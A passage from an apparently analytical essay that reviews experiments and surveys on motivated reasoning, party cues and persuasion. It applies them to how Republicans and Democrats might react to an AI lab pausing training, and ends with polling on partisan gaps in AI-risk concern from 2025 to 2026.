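In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner behaves as if he had received one extra piece of evidence for the conclusion he prefers. He multiplies his odds by the unbiased likelihood ratio and then by a second number that depends on what he wants to believe. In the experiment, participants gave messages on neutral questions about a 58% chance of being true, on average. If that falls to 53% for an unwelcome message, the second number is roughly 0.82.

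In the invented example, a pause has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the viewer, and the news raises her belief that AI is seriously dangerous from 20% to 50%. Multiplying that ratio by 0.82 reduces it to about 3.3, and her belief rises only to 45%. The same calculation gives about 42% for the strongest partisans in Thaler's sample, so the attenuation would be fairly mild.

The same bias would have a larger effect on weaker evidence. If a company only issues a worried statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the bias reduces the ratio to 0.98, and the statement has almost no effect. Because a fixed bias can cancel a signal that costs the speaker little but only weaken one that costs a lot, there is reason to think that cost still matters to an audience that would rather not believe the speaker.

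But Thaler's messages contained no evidence about the source, so we can't tell from his experiment whether the bias stays the same as the evidence gets stronger. People may resist stronger evidence more. A pause can also be interpreted in more ways than a message with only two possible forms. Participants in the experiment answered privately and had money at stake, and the bias could easily be larger among friends who talk about the news and lose no money for being wrong.

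### Changing only the order of the information

People rarely learn whether the truth lies above or below a number they have just written down, so a test that uses ordinary political information would be more realistic. Little and Nunnari based one on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in. A motivated reasoner who learns that her party supports a proposal may then ignore or forget an argument against it. She has no partisan reason to ignore the argument if she reads it before she knows where her party stands, so her party's endorsement should have more effect when it comes first.

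In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real proposals from state ballots, including one that would have introduced ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposal, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents or the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, either before or after they saw the politicians' positions, in random order.

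Some of the results resembled those that researchers had often taken as proof of bias, but unbiased people could react in the same way. Participants rated reasons that agreed with their existing view about 10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party made them about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposal. This was more than twice the effect of reading a favourable reason instead of an unfavourable one.

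Putting the endorsement first made no clear difference. Its effect was 0.8 points smaller when it came first, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. Little and Nunnari also found no sign that people forgot reasons against their party's position.

A second study gave another 1,500 people a different motive. They had to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a bonus for the more persuasive writers, and did not see either party's position. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people who had to argue for the proposal were about 7 points more likely to support it than people who had to argue against it. The difference was about 12 points among those who knew their side before reading. Knowing what they would have to argue seems to have changed how they read the information.

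Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may activate motivated reasoning more than partisanship does, and suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. If so, a voter who reads about a lab's pause on her own may judge it reasonably well, while the politicians and activists who discuss it on television may not. But she may later take her party's cues from them, so their bias could still affect her.

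The first study used proposals with no strong connection to either party, while Thaler used topics, such as guns and crime, that had divided the parties for decades. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that a party's endorsement is not enough to create a bias and that people become defensive mainly about subjects their side already cares about. Little and Nunnari could not easily check this with a subject like abortion, because participants would already know where the parties stood. Their test would also miss the bias of someone whose wishes had distorted his beliefs before the experiment but who treated each new piece of evidence fairly, because the order would not matter.

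### Whether skilled reasoners are more biased

Kahan predicts that skilled reasoners will be the most polarised. Ordinary distrust does not obviously imply this, so the prediction could help separate the two explanations. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), in which Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. One version compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public with cities that had not.

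| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in about 75% of the cities with a ban and in about 84% of those without one, so cities with a ban did worse. The ban can seem to work at first glance because 223 is by far the largest number. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the correct answer favoured the ban. Two further versions used the same numbers to describe the effect of a skin cream on a rash.

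People with greater numeracy, or skill with numbers, were more likely to get the answer right when the table was about skin cream, whatever their politics. When it was about guns, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their side. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their politics than when the data contradicted them. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps supports the claim that skill makes bias worse, but it had a wide margin of error.

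Even if the difference is real, prior beliefs could explain it without any wish to protect a group. People sensibly check their arithmetic when an answer surprises them. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime may accept the first-glance answer if it agrees with her, but look again if it doesn't. Only a person with some skill will then find the mistake, so the gap could be wider among the most numerate. The study uses outcome switching, so Tappin and colleagues' criticism applies to it.

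Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and four colleagues did not find the same clear widening of the gap among numerate people. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand stated their result in the title of *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). Researchers draw a probability sample at random from the population, which makes it more representative than a panel of volunteers.

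Thaler's experiment supports the same conclusion, since education changed the size of the bias by no more than about 3 points in either direction. Education is not the same as numeracy, but if reasoning skill made people much more biased, graduates would probably be noticeably more biased than non-graduates.

These results give little support to the strong claim that the best reasoners polarise most. They also do not show that skill removes the bias, since educated people in Thaler's study were about as biased as everyone else. A lab may therefore still be able to persuade a well-informed audience, but it can't rely on intelligent readers to be impartial.

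In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) ran two large experiments to test whether people rely on party cues because they put too little effort into thinking or because they lack information. They found that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking by itself did not. People may use a party's position as a substitute for facts they lack, and telling them to think harder would not supply those facts. A lab that publishes its test results might therefore reduce the influence of party leaders more than one that asks the public to keep an open mind.

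### Learning about scientists as well as from them

If distrust explains much of the disagreement between the parties, people's opinions of a source should help predict how they respond to it. Orchinik and colleagues tested this with 2,545 Americans, including the 847 who had judged climate change and climate scientists at several imagined levels of scientific agreement. Participants rated the skill and bias of scientists who accepted climate change and of those who did not. Skill was the chance that a scientist would discover the truth if he was unbiased, and bias was the chance that he would state an opinion regardless of the evidence.

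At the start, Republicans thought the dissenting scientists were credible and Democrats did not. Both parties still updated in similar ways, as we would expect if they honestly disagreed about sources, although motivated reasoning could also produce this pattern.

When the imagined agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change. This may not mean that near-unanimity made them suspicious, because a 2-point rise in agreement should increase belief by only about half a point on a 100-point scale, and small inconsistencies in people's answers could easily hide that. Changes in participants' opinions of the scientists explained only about 12% of the variation in these small shifts, and a model based on party, ideology, education and other characteristics explained only 7%.

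Orchinik and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of scientific agreement came from changes in people's opinion of the scientists. The share was 45% in their main sample, 40% in a second and only 9% in a third. These estimates are unstable. They are also hard to interpret, because the researchers randomly varied the level of agreement but not people's opinion of the scientists. Someone who did not want to believe in climate change could have rated both the scientists and the science lower for that reason.

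The other two groups provide better evidence, because each read a randomly assigned paragraph before answering. The paragraph on the history of climate science raised belief in climate change, and also raised the perceived skill of scientists who accept climate change by about 2 points. The other paragraph, which explained how scientific institutions limit bias, probably raised perceived skill too, but its effect on belief in climate change was uncertain. Neither paragraph had much effect on the scientists' perceived bias.

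The paragraph about institutions argued that the scientists were honest, but readers did not come away thinking them more honest. The same may happen to any organisation that wants the public to think it honest, such as a lab that responds to suspicion by describing its ethics board or internal rules. But writing a paragraph requires no sacrifice, and Orchinik and colleagues did not test a signal that does.

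### Why the difference matters in practice

If people doubt a lab because they think it might be lying, the lab can give them better evidence. It could let outside evaluators see the test results that led to the pause, or state in advance what would have to change before it resumed training, so anyone could later check whether it had kept its word. These steps would be harder for a lab with a political motive to fake.

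None of this helps much if a voter doubts the lab because believing it would put her at odds with her friends. The lab would then need to make the belief less threatening, for instance by keeping the pause separate from any policy her party dislikes. But that would give no new evidence to a voter who doubts the lab because she thinks it may be dishonest.

A lab could waste effort if it confuses reasonable distrust with group loyalty. It may look for a more likeable messenger when its critics are asking for test results, or publish repeated audits without changing the minds of people who reject them out of party loyalty. The evidence suggests that both problems exist. The bias Thaler found is real but modest, and much of what earlier studies counted as bias may have been reasonable distrust.

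Researchers could test whether distrust or identity matters more for a pause by varying two things independently. Some participants would read that outside auditors had confirmed the lab's reasons, and others would not. Some would also read about a proposal their party opposed, such as a new regulator for one party or industry self-regulation for the other. If the auditors' confirmation closed most of the gap between the parties, the gap was probably due to distrust. If the gap closed only when the unwelcome proposal was absent, identity would be the better explanation. The proposal would have to come from someone with no connection to the lab, so that it did not suggest a political motive for the pause.

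## Large experiments on how much party resistance reduces persuasion

Thaler's messages gave readers no reason to trust or distrust their source, but political news usually does. Other researchers have tested how much party resistance matters with ordinary arguments and facts by showing them to thousands of people and measuring how much members of each party changed their views.

### Opposed groups usually move the same way

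In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Yale political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people change their minds in response to political information even when they dislike its conclusion. He drew on 23 survey experiments on topics such as gun control, immigration, free trade and drone strikes. He ran some with colleagues, repeated others on new samples and reanalysed the rest. His 2021 draft puts the typical effect of an opinion article or video advertisement at about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

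The book's title refers to parallel lines on a graph. Republicans and Democrats start from different opinions, but new information moves both groups in the same direction by about the same amount. The strong version of this claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to disprove, and Coppock accepts that effects sometimes differ a little. The weak version is that backlash does not occur, and he found no instance of it in any of his experiments. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested more than fifty factual corrections and also found no backlash.

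Coppock's main example is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. Some participants read a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment with 860 people from Mechanical Turk and with 518 policy professionals, including congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. The table shows how much the article raised support, with 95% margins of error.

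| Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 1.13 ± 0.39 | 0.54 ± 0.29 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 ± 0.49 | 0.29 ± 0.39 |

There is no sign of backlash here, but the Democrats on Mechanical Turk moved only about half as far as the Republicans, a larger difference than chance would easily produce. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among these Republicans and 58% among the Democrats, so the article's effect on Democrats was by then about a third of its effect on Republicans. Coppock calls the pattern parallel because everyone moved the same way, but it is also a clear case of attenuation. It may not be typical, since party made little difference across all the newspaper articles in that study.

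Other researchers have found unequal effects too. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that messages written by a language model moved strong Democrats about 5 points further than strong Republicans on the study's scale of policy support. For messages written by people, the gap was about 4 points. People who already favoured a policy also moved further, so prior opinion may explain some of the difference between the parties.

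The belief that unwelcome evidence backfires owes much to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one on each side. Both groups reported that their views had become more extreme. But everyone read both studies, so there was no comparison group, and participants had to judge for themselves how much their views had changed. When Andrew Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 682 people, they varied which evidence each person read and asked for opinions directly. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

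Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments but not group cues, which tell people who supports a position and can move the two parties in opposite directions. In a 2019 draft, he imagines a progressive who argues with her uncle about a border wall. Afterward she likes the wall slightly less, because she now associates it with people she dislikes, and her opinion of her uncle falls from 90 out of 100 to 8. But his arguments about security raise her support for other border measures from 20 to 25. Coppock thinks researchers often mistake this kind of anger for a failure to persuade.

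Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). John Sides and Eunji Kim pointed out that most real political messages carry group cues, and Sides added that the parties have moved apart on many issues in national polls. Little argued that motivated reasoning usually weakens the effect of information and does not often reverse it. If he is right, the absence of backlash is weak evidence about whether people are biased. Sides also asked whether persuasion is still parallel when one party moves two or three times as far as the other, as roughly happened with the flat tax.

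### Arguments against a party leader's position

Coppock left party cues aside, but Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested them directly against persuasive messages, using 24 policy issues, 48 messages and cues from Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Tappin and Rand write in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that the team surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in September 2021, all of whom had voted for their own party's candidate in 2020. Each gave an opinion on five issues, which produced more than 20,000 answers.

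Before each answer, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding suspected terrorists, and some read a paragraph citing a Senate report that found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. The researchers expected the paragraph to have less effect on people who knew that Trump disagreed with it.

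Across issues and demographic groups, the messages changed attitudes by similar amounts whether or not people knew their leader's position. The leader's position also changed attitudes, often by more than the message did. People seem to have taken both into account as separate pieces of evidence.

A leader's opposition can therefore outweigh an argument without reducing the argument's effect. In a hypothetical example, a party's supporters rate the danger of AI at 50 out of 100. A lab's argument adds 5 points, and learning that their leader dismisses the danger subtracts 6. Supporters who hear both end up at 49, but without the argument they would have ended up at 44. A poll would show only that supporters had become slightly less worried.

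Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data, and the main results held up under several further checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether new participants would respond the same way. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand point out that they gave people only the leader's position. In ordinary politics, sympathetic media would supply reasons for that position and might attack the people on the other side.

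### Why an earlier experiment found that party overwhelmed policy

Twenty years earlier, Geoffrey Cohen, who also worked on self-affirmation, had reached a much bleaker conclusion in "Party over Policy" (2003). He gave liberal and conservative students a news report about either a generous or a strict welfare programme. When the report did not mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When the report mentioned them, students supported whichever programme their party supported, almost regardless of its content. They also denied that their party had influenced them, though they expected it to influence other people.

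Later research supports part of Cohen's finding. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites work by Seth Hill and Gregory Huber in which people moved closer to their party's legislators after learning how each party had voted. That shows that party cues have an effect, but not that they almost eliminate the effect of everything else, as Cohen had found.

John Bullock tested the stronger claim in "Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate" (2011). In two experiments, he described a policy in detail and varied both its content and the positions each party's politicians took on it. The content affected people's attitudes at least as much as the politicians' positions did, and those positions did not seem to stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock cautioned that people rarely know this much about a policy outside an experiment.

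Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Cohen's students had to judge an unfamiliar programme, and they couldn't tell whether it would work from knowing how generous it was, so they could reasonably rely on their party's position. Cohen found that the party's position even changed what students assumed about the programme's factual qualities and its moral meaning. In the 2023 experiment, the issues were already in the news, and participants read arguments that gave them explicit reasons to disagree with their leader. Cohen also studied small groups of students, and small studies with striking results tend to overestimate the size of the effect.

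AI policy may be more like Cohen's welfare programmes than like waterboarding. Most voters know little about how a lab trains or tests a model, so they may learn less from a bare announcement that a company has paused than from their party's reaction to it.

### Telling people how many scientists agree

Kahan's work on expert credibility led to a long dispute about whether it helps to tell people that about 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Kahan expected this to fail or to increase polarisation, because people would judge the figure, like the experts themselves, by their cultural values. Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and Edward Maibach argued instead that the perceived consensus is a "gateway belief". On this view, people who learn that scientists agree become more certain that climate change is real and more worried about it, and then more willing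 to support action.

In a 2015 experiment, they and a colleague gave 989 people one of ten versions of the consensus message and compared them with a control group of 115. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 12.8 points. Kahan reanalysed the data and confirmed this result, but he found no significant difference between the groups in their final answers about climate change itself or in their support for action. He argued that the researchers had therefore shown only that the message changed people's estimates of the consensus.

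Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion*, answered that Kahan should have compared how much each person's answers changed, which removes much of the variation caused by different starting opinions. Half of those who read the message changed their belief in human causes by more than the median amount, compared with 35% of the control group. They also argued that a message can work through a chain of beliefs even if its total effect is too small to detect.

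The reply about individual changes is sound, but the argument about chains of beliefs is less useful to anyone choosing a message, who needs to know the message's total effect. The researchers had also randomly assigned the message but not people's beliefs about the consensus. The original control group had only 115 people, so a comparison of final answers would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, and Kahan could easily have missed a smaller one.

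A replication with 6,301 people gave clearer results. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points among people who read the message and 0.6 among those who didn't. Belief in human causes, measured from 1 to 7, rose by 0.27 and 0.07. The difference of 0.20 is about 3% of the scale. Orchinik and colleagues' estimate implies a similar effect, since a 16-point rise in estimated agreement, at 0.24 points of belief per point, would increase belief by about 4 points out of 100. When Kahan objected that such a large sample could make a trivial effect statistically significant, van der Linden and colleagues told readers to look at the size of the effect. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether an effect of this size was worth a campaign.

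In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and many co-authors, including van der Linden, published a test of a consensus message with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations on average. It strengthened beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and increased worry by about 0.05, but it did not increase support for public action. The message worked better among right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists, who tended to underestimate the consensus more to begin with.

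These results contradict the prediction that consensus messages generally polarise people, but Kahan was right that correcting beliefs about scientists changes little else. They also show why a group that resists a message can still be persuaded more than other groups if it has more to learn from it. Similarly, people who have never heard that AI developers worry about their own products might learn more from a pause than people who already follow the subject.

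### When the source takes a side

The consensus message reported scientists' views on the climate without mentioning how they voted. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them asked to see the *Nature* articles he offered on how well vaccines worked. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, if at all, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's view of either candidate.

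The journal therefore lost credibility with one group without gaining much with the other. This is close to reclassification, except that Trump supporters may never have thought of *Nature* as one of their own. They seem to have stopped seeing it as a neutral expert and started seeing it as an opponent. Zhang tested only one endorsement, of a Democrat, so his results do not show how Democrats would react to a journal that endorsed a Republican.

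*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compares political endorsements with other messages about Covid-19, using ten experiments with 85,191 survey respondents between 2020 and 2022. The table shows some of the average effects, in percentage points, on willingness to get a vaccine or booster, or on support for official mask guidance.

| Message | Average effect | Difference between the parties |
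|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine, October 2020 | −9.2 | Negative among Democrats, positive among strong Republicans |
| Anthony Fauci endorses a vaccine, October 2020 | +5.5 | None clear |
| Biden endorses the vaccine, spring 2021 | −9.7 | None clear |
| Obama endorses the vaccine, spring 2021 | −10.9 | None clear |
| Health agency's mask guidance, June 2021 | +6.0 | None clear |
| Contagiousness of the Delta variant, September 2021 | +1.6 | None clear |
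| Winter surge and boosters, October 2022 | +8.3 | None clear |

The first row shows a real backlash, because Democrats became less willing to take a vaccine when they learned that Trump had endorsed it. They may have had a reason other than protecting their group's beliefs. The question described a vaccine given fast-track approval, weeks before an election, so a Democrat might reasonably have worried that the president had pressured regulators. When Trump and Fauci, a senior government scientist, endorsed the vaccine together, both the average fall in willingness and the difference between the parties disappeared.

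The effect of Biden's and Obama's endorsements is harder to explain by party loyalty, since they also discouraged Democrats. By then the researchers were surveying only unvaccinated people, who may have had unusually weak ties to their party. Perhaps any politician's name made the vaccine seem more political to them. The result surprised the researchers, who had not registered their analyses in advance.

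The information and guidance messages seem to have had similar effects in both parties, but the data don't rule out a somewhat weaker effect in one. For the June mask guidance, the difference between strong Democrats and strong Republicans has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 3.5 points, so the effect could have been about 8 points in one group and 4 in the other. The margin for the booster message is about 7 points, nearly as large as the effect. We can be fairly confident that these messages did not persuade one party and repel the other, but not that they worked equally well on both.

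### A chatbot with a reputation for bias

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured this kind of reduction in persuasion more directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a short written conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to persuade people of the economists' view without making up evidence.

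Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first group saw no notice. The second read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of the direction of the bias. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The fourth read the same notice with true statements linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the other party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inauguration and saw a picture of him with Trump.

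Without a notice, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the longer notice about the other party, it fell by 0.86 points, so the notice reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). The shorter notice reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a notice, 34% of people abandoned the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22% after the longer notice. Most of the persuasive effect remained, and there was no backlash.

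The notice that mentioned no direction had almost no effect, so a general reminder that AI makes mistakes can't explain the result. People responded to the suggestion that the chatbot leaned against their side. Adding Altman's donations and photograph made no clear difference, although the researchers did not test those details separately.

The reduction in persuasion was similar for Republicans and Democrats. It was slightly larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The reduction also did not clearly depend on how strongly people identified with their party, or on whether the mistaken belief was one their party tended to hold. A Democrat who believed that tax cuts pay for themselves also became harder to persuade, even though giving up that belief would have brought her closer to her party's usual position. This suggests that the threat came from the speaker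 rather than the message.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that people who had read the longer notice wrote more and argued more in the conversations, but were no more dismissive. The researchers see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since people with a side to defend look for counterarguments. But someone who has just learned that an adviser may be slanted also has good reason to ask harder questions, so the identification problem remains. And if people were defending their party, it's surprising that the strongest partisans did not resist more than others.

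### A contrary leader and a hostile speaker

Together, the 2023 and 2026 experiments suggest that a message may lose less of its persuasive effect when people learn that a party leader disagrees with it than when they believe the speaker is hostile to the party. People can weigh the leader's opinion alongside the argument, but if they believe the speaker is hostile, they have a reason to doubt everything the speaker tells them.

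Readers do not seem to treat a speaker as hostile just because he belongs to the other party. In Berinsky's study of the "death panel" rumour, Republicans did not dismiss a correction that quoted a Democrat, although it also quoted groups from outside politics. Democrats moved some way towards Rand Paul's flat tax even though a label identified him as a Republican. In his article, Paul attacked the tax authorities and Washington corruption, and spent little of it criticising Democrats. A speaker who seemed to be campaigning against his readers might have persuaded them less.

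The two experiments differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Participants in 2023 read short messages on 24 political issues, while those in 2026 discussed economics with a chatbot that could answer them. A contrary leader might reduce persuasion more in a conversation, or a hostile reputation might reduce it less for a written message. The 2023 experiment also used the leaders' stated positions, while the 2026 experiment used an accusation about the speaker. A leader who disagrees with a message may have a very different effect from one who says the speaker is working for the other side, and neither experiment compared the two. The pattern is a plausible hypothesis that fits the available results, but no single study has established it.

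If a reputation for hostility removed 28% of the trusting viewer's 30-point rise in the running example, she would end at about 42% instead of 50%, which happens to match the earlier estimate for Thaler's strongest partisans. The percentage may not carry over from a chatbot to a pause, but a reduction of this size would still leave most of the signal's effect.

A lab can't stop a party leader from disagreeing with it, but it may be able to avoid becoming known as that leader's opponent. Zhang's result suggests that an endorsement that changes few votes can still damage trust. The risk is the same whether a lab supports Democrats or Republicans.

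### What a single exposure leaves out

All these experiments measured reactions to something people had just read. Coppock found that about a third to a half of a typical message's effect remained after ten days. In the one study where he checked again after a month, it had not fallen further. Party cues also fade. Tappin and Hewitt found in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that about half of the cues' effect remained after three days. A leader can renew the cue by commenting on a subject every week, while a company may announce a pause only once.

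Repetition may not favour the party leader indefinitely. In the discussion of Coppock's book, Little suggested that people learn less from hearing the same party cue again, whereas a persuader can keep offering new arguments. A lab that published new test results during a pause would give people more information than one that repeated its original statement. But critics can produce new arguments too. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that misleading counterclaims can cancel the effect of a consensus message, unless people have been warned about them beforehand.

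Experiments also make people pay attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had agreed to talk to ChatGPT and could not simply ignore it, while Zhang's could decline *Nature*'s articles, and many Trump supporters did. The 28% figure may therefore understate the damage that a hostile reputation does. If such a reputation reduced the number of people who read a lab's explanation by a third, and the effect on those who did read it by 28%, the total effect would fall by 52%.

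On the other hand, a notice shown just before a conversation may have an unusually strong effect. Between 76% and 80% of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants could recall afterwards whether the notice had mentioned a bias, and which one. Someone who saw the same accusation on the news might forget it before she next used the chatbot. She might also have found the chatbot reliable for months, which would be some evidence against the accusation.

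Most people in the group that saw no notice did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, though Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. If many people later came to see AI companies as political opponents, another notice might add little to their existing suspicion. An experiment could then find almost no effect from the notice even though distrust was reducing persuasion in every group, including the one that had not read it.

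## Surveys of how far AI risk divides Americans by party

ChatGPT became less persuasive when DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that it leaned towards the other party. If many Americans already think of AI risk as one party's cause, or of AI companies as one party's allies, a lab that pauses will start with a similar disadvantage. In polls from 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI. By the autumn of 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried, but about half of Republicans also thought AI was developing too quickly.

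### Party gaps from April 2025 to October 2026

Pollsters differ in how they define a party's supporters. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) includes independents who lean towards the party. A Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) instead compared people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump.

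The polls also recruited people differently. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed members of a panel that anyone can join, and YouGov reports a second poll in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Random recruitment is more reliable. AP-NORC used it for a poll of 2,140 adults, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos also used it for a poll of 2,545, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. University researchers ran the other two polls in the table. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), of the University of Massachusetts, ran one. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), reports the other, a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults.

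Text in quotation marks in the table is the pollster's wording, and the rest is paraphrase. A positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Date | Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | University of Massachusetts, in Eichen and colleagues | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
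| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | "Robots / artificial intelligence" is among the three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | 12% | 18% | −6 |
| 7–16 October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | Very or extremely risky, when asked "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for… society?" | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, in The Blaze | AI development should pause to reduce the risks | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | +14 |
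| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | AI technology in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| 9–13 October 2026 | ABC, in The Pulse of NH | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |

The surveys in the table asked different questions, so the apparent growth in the gap, from close to zero in 2025 to about 20 points by the autumn of 2026, may partly reflect the choice of question. That choice alone can change the gap by almost as much. In the ABC poll, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (68% against 55%). On greater economic inequality, which divided the parties long before anyone connected it with AI, the gap was 30 points (66% against 36%).

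The gap a journalist could truthfully report also depends on which answers are counted. In the Politico poll, 17% of both Harris voters and Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the figures to 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters, a gap of 9 points. Adding those who saw a moderate risk as well brings them to 72% and 61%, a gap of 11 points.

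Wording also affects how worried the whole public appears to be. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, only 33% told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of extinction. The same person could be somewhat concerned and not call the risk high, since it is reasonable to worry somewhat about a small chance of something terrible. Most Democrats (60%) and most Republicans did not call the risk high on ABC's question.

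The one negative gap in the table probably doesn't mean that Republicans were more afraid of AI in August 2025. YouGov interviewed 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, so a 6-point difference could be due to chance. Respondents could also choose only three causes of extinction, and more than half of Democrats chose climate change, which left them two choices for all other causes, including AI.

Eichen and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. They still described the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, since party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, race, education and other characteristics. But ideology is much of what separates Republicans from Democrats, so adjusting for it removes part of the division a lab would face. Other research from 2025 also found little division. Eom and colleagues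 found a much larger gap between age groups than between parties, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 and 44% of those over 64 calling AI very or extremely risky for society. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI.

### Questions that pollsters have asked more than once

The next table shows four questions that pollsters asked at different times, so we can see whether the parties have moved apart. The question about the human race comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans. The last two come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each pair of figures lists Democrats or liberals first.

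| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% and 59% (2023) | 51% and 50% (June 2025) | −13 to +1 |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of the human race | 42% and 45% (2023) | 61% and 44% (September 2026) | −3 to +17 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 54% and 70% (2024) | 74% and 61% (February 2026) | −16 to +13 |
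| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% and 60% (2024) | 65% and 53% (February 2026) | −1 to +12 |

All four gaps moved in the same direction. Republicans or conservatives started out slightly or clearly more wary, and Democrats or liberals ended up at least as wary. This shift is better evidence of partisan coding than the growing gaps in the first table, and it began well before the calls for slower development in September 2026. In 2021 only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 they had caught up with Republicans.

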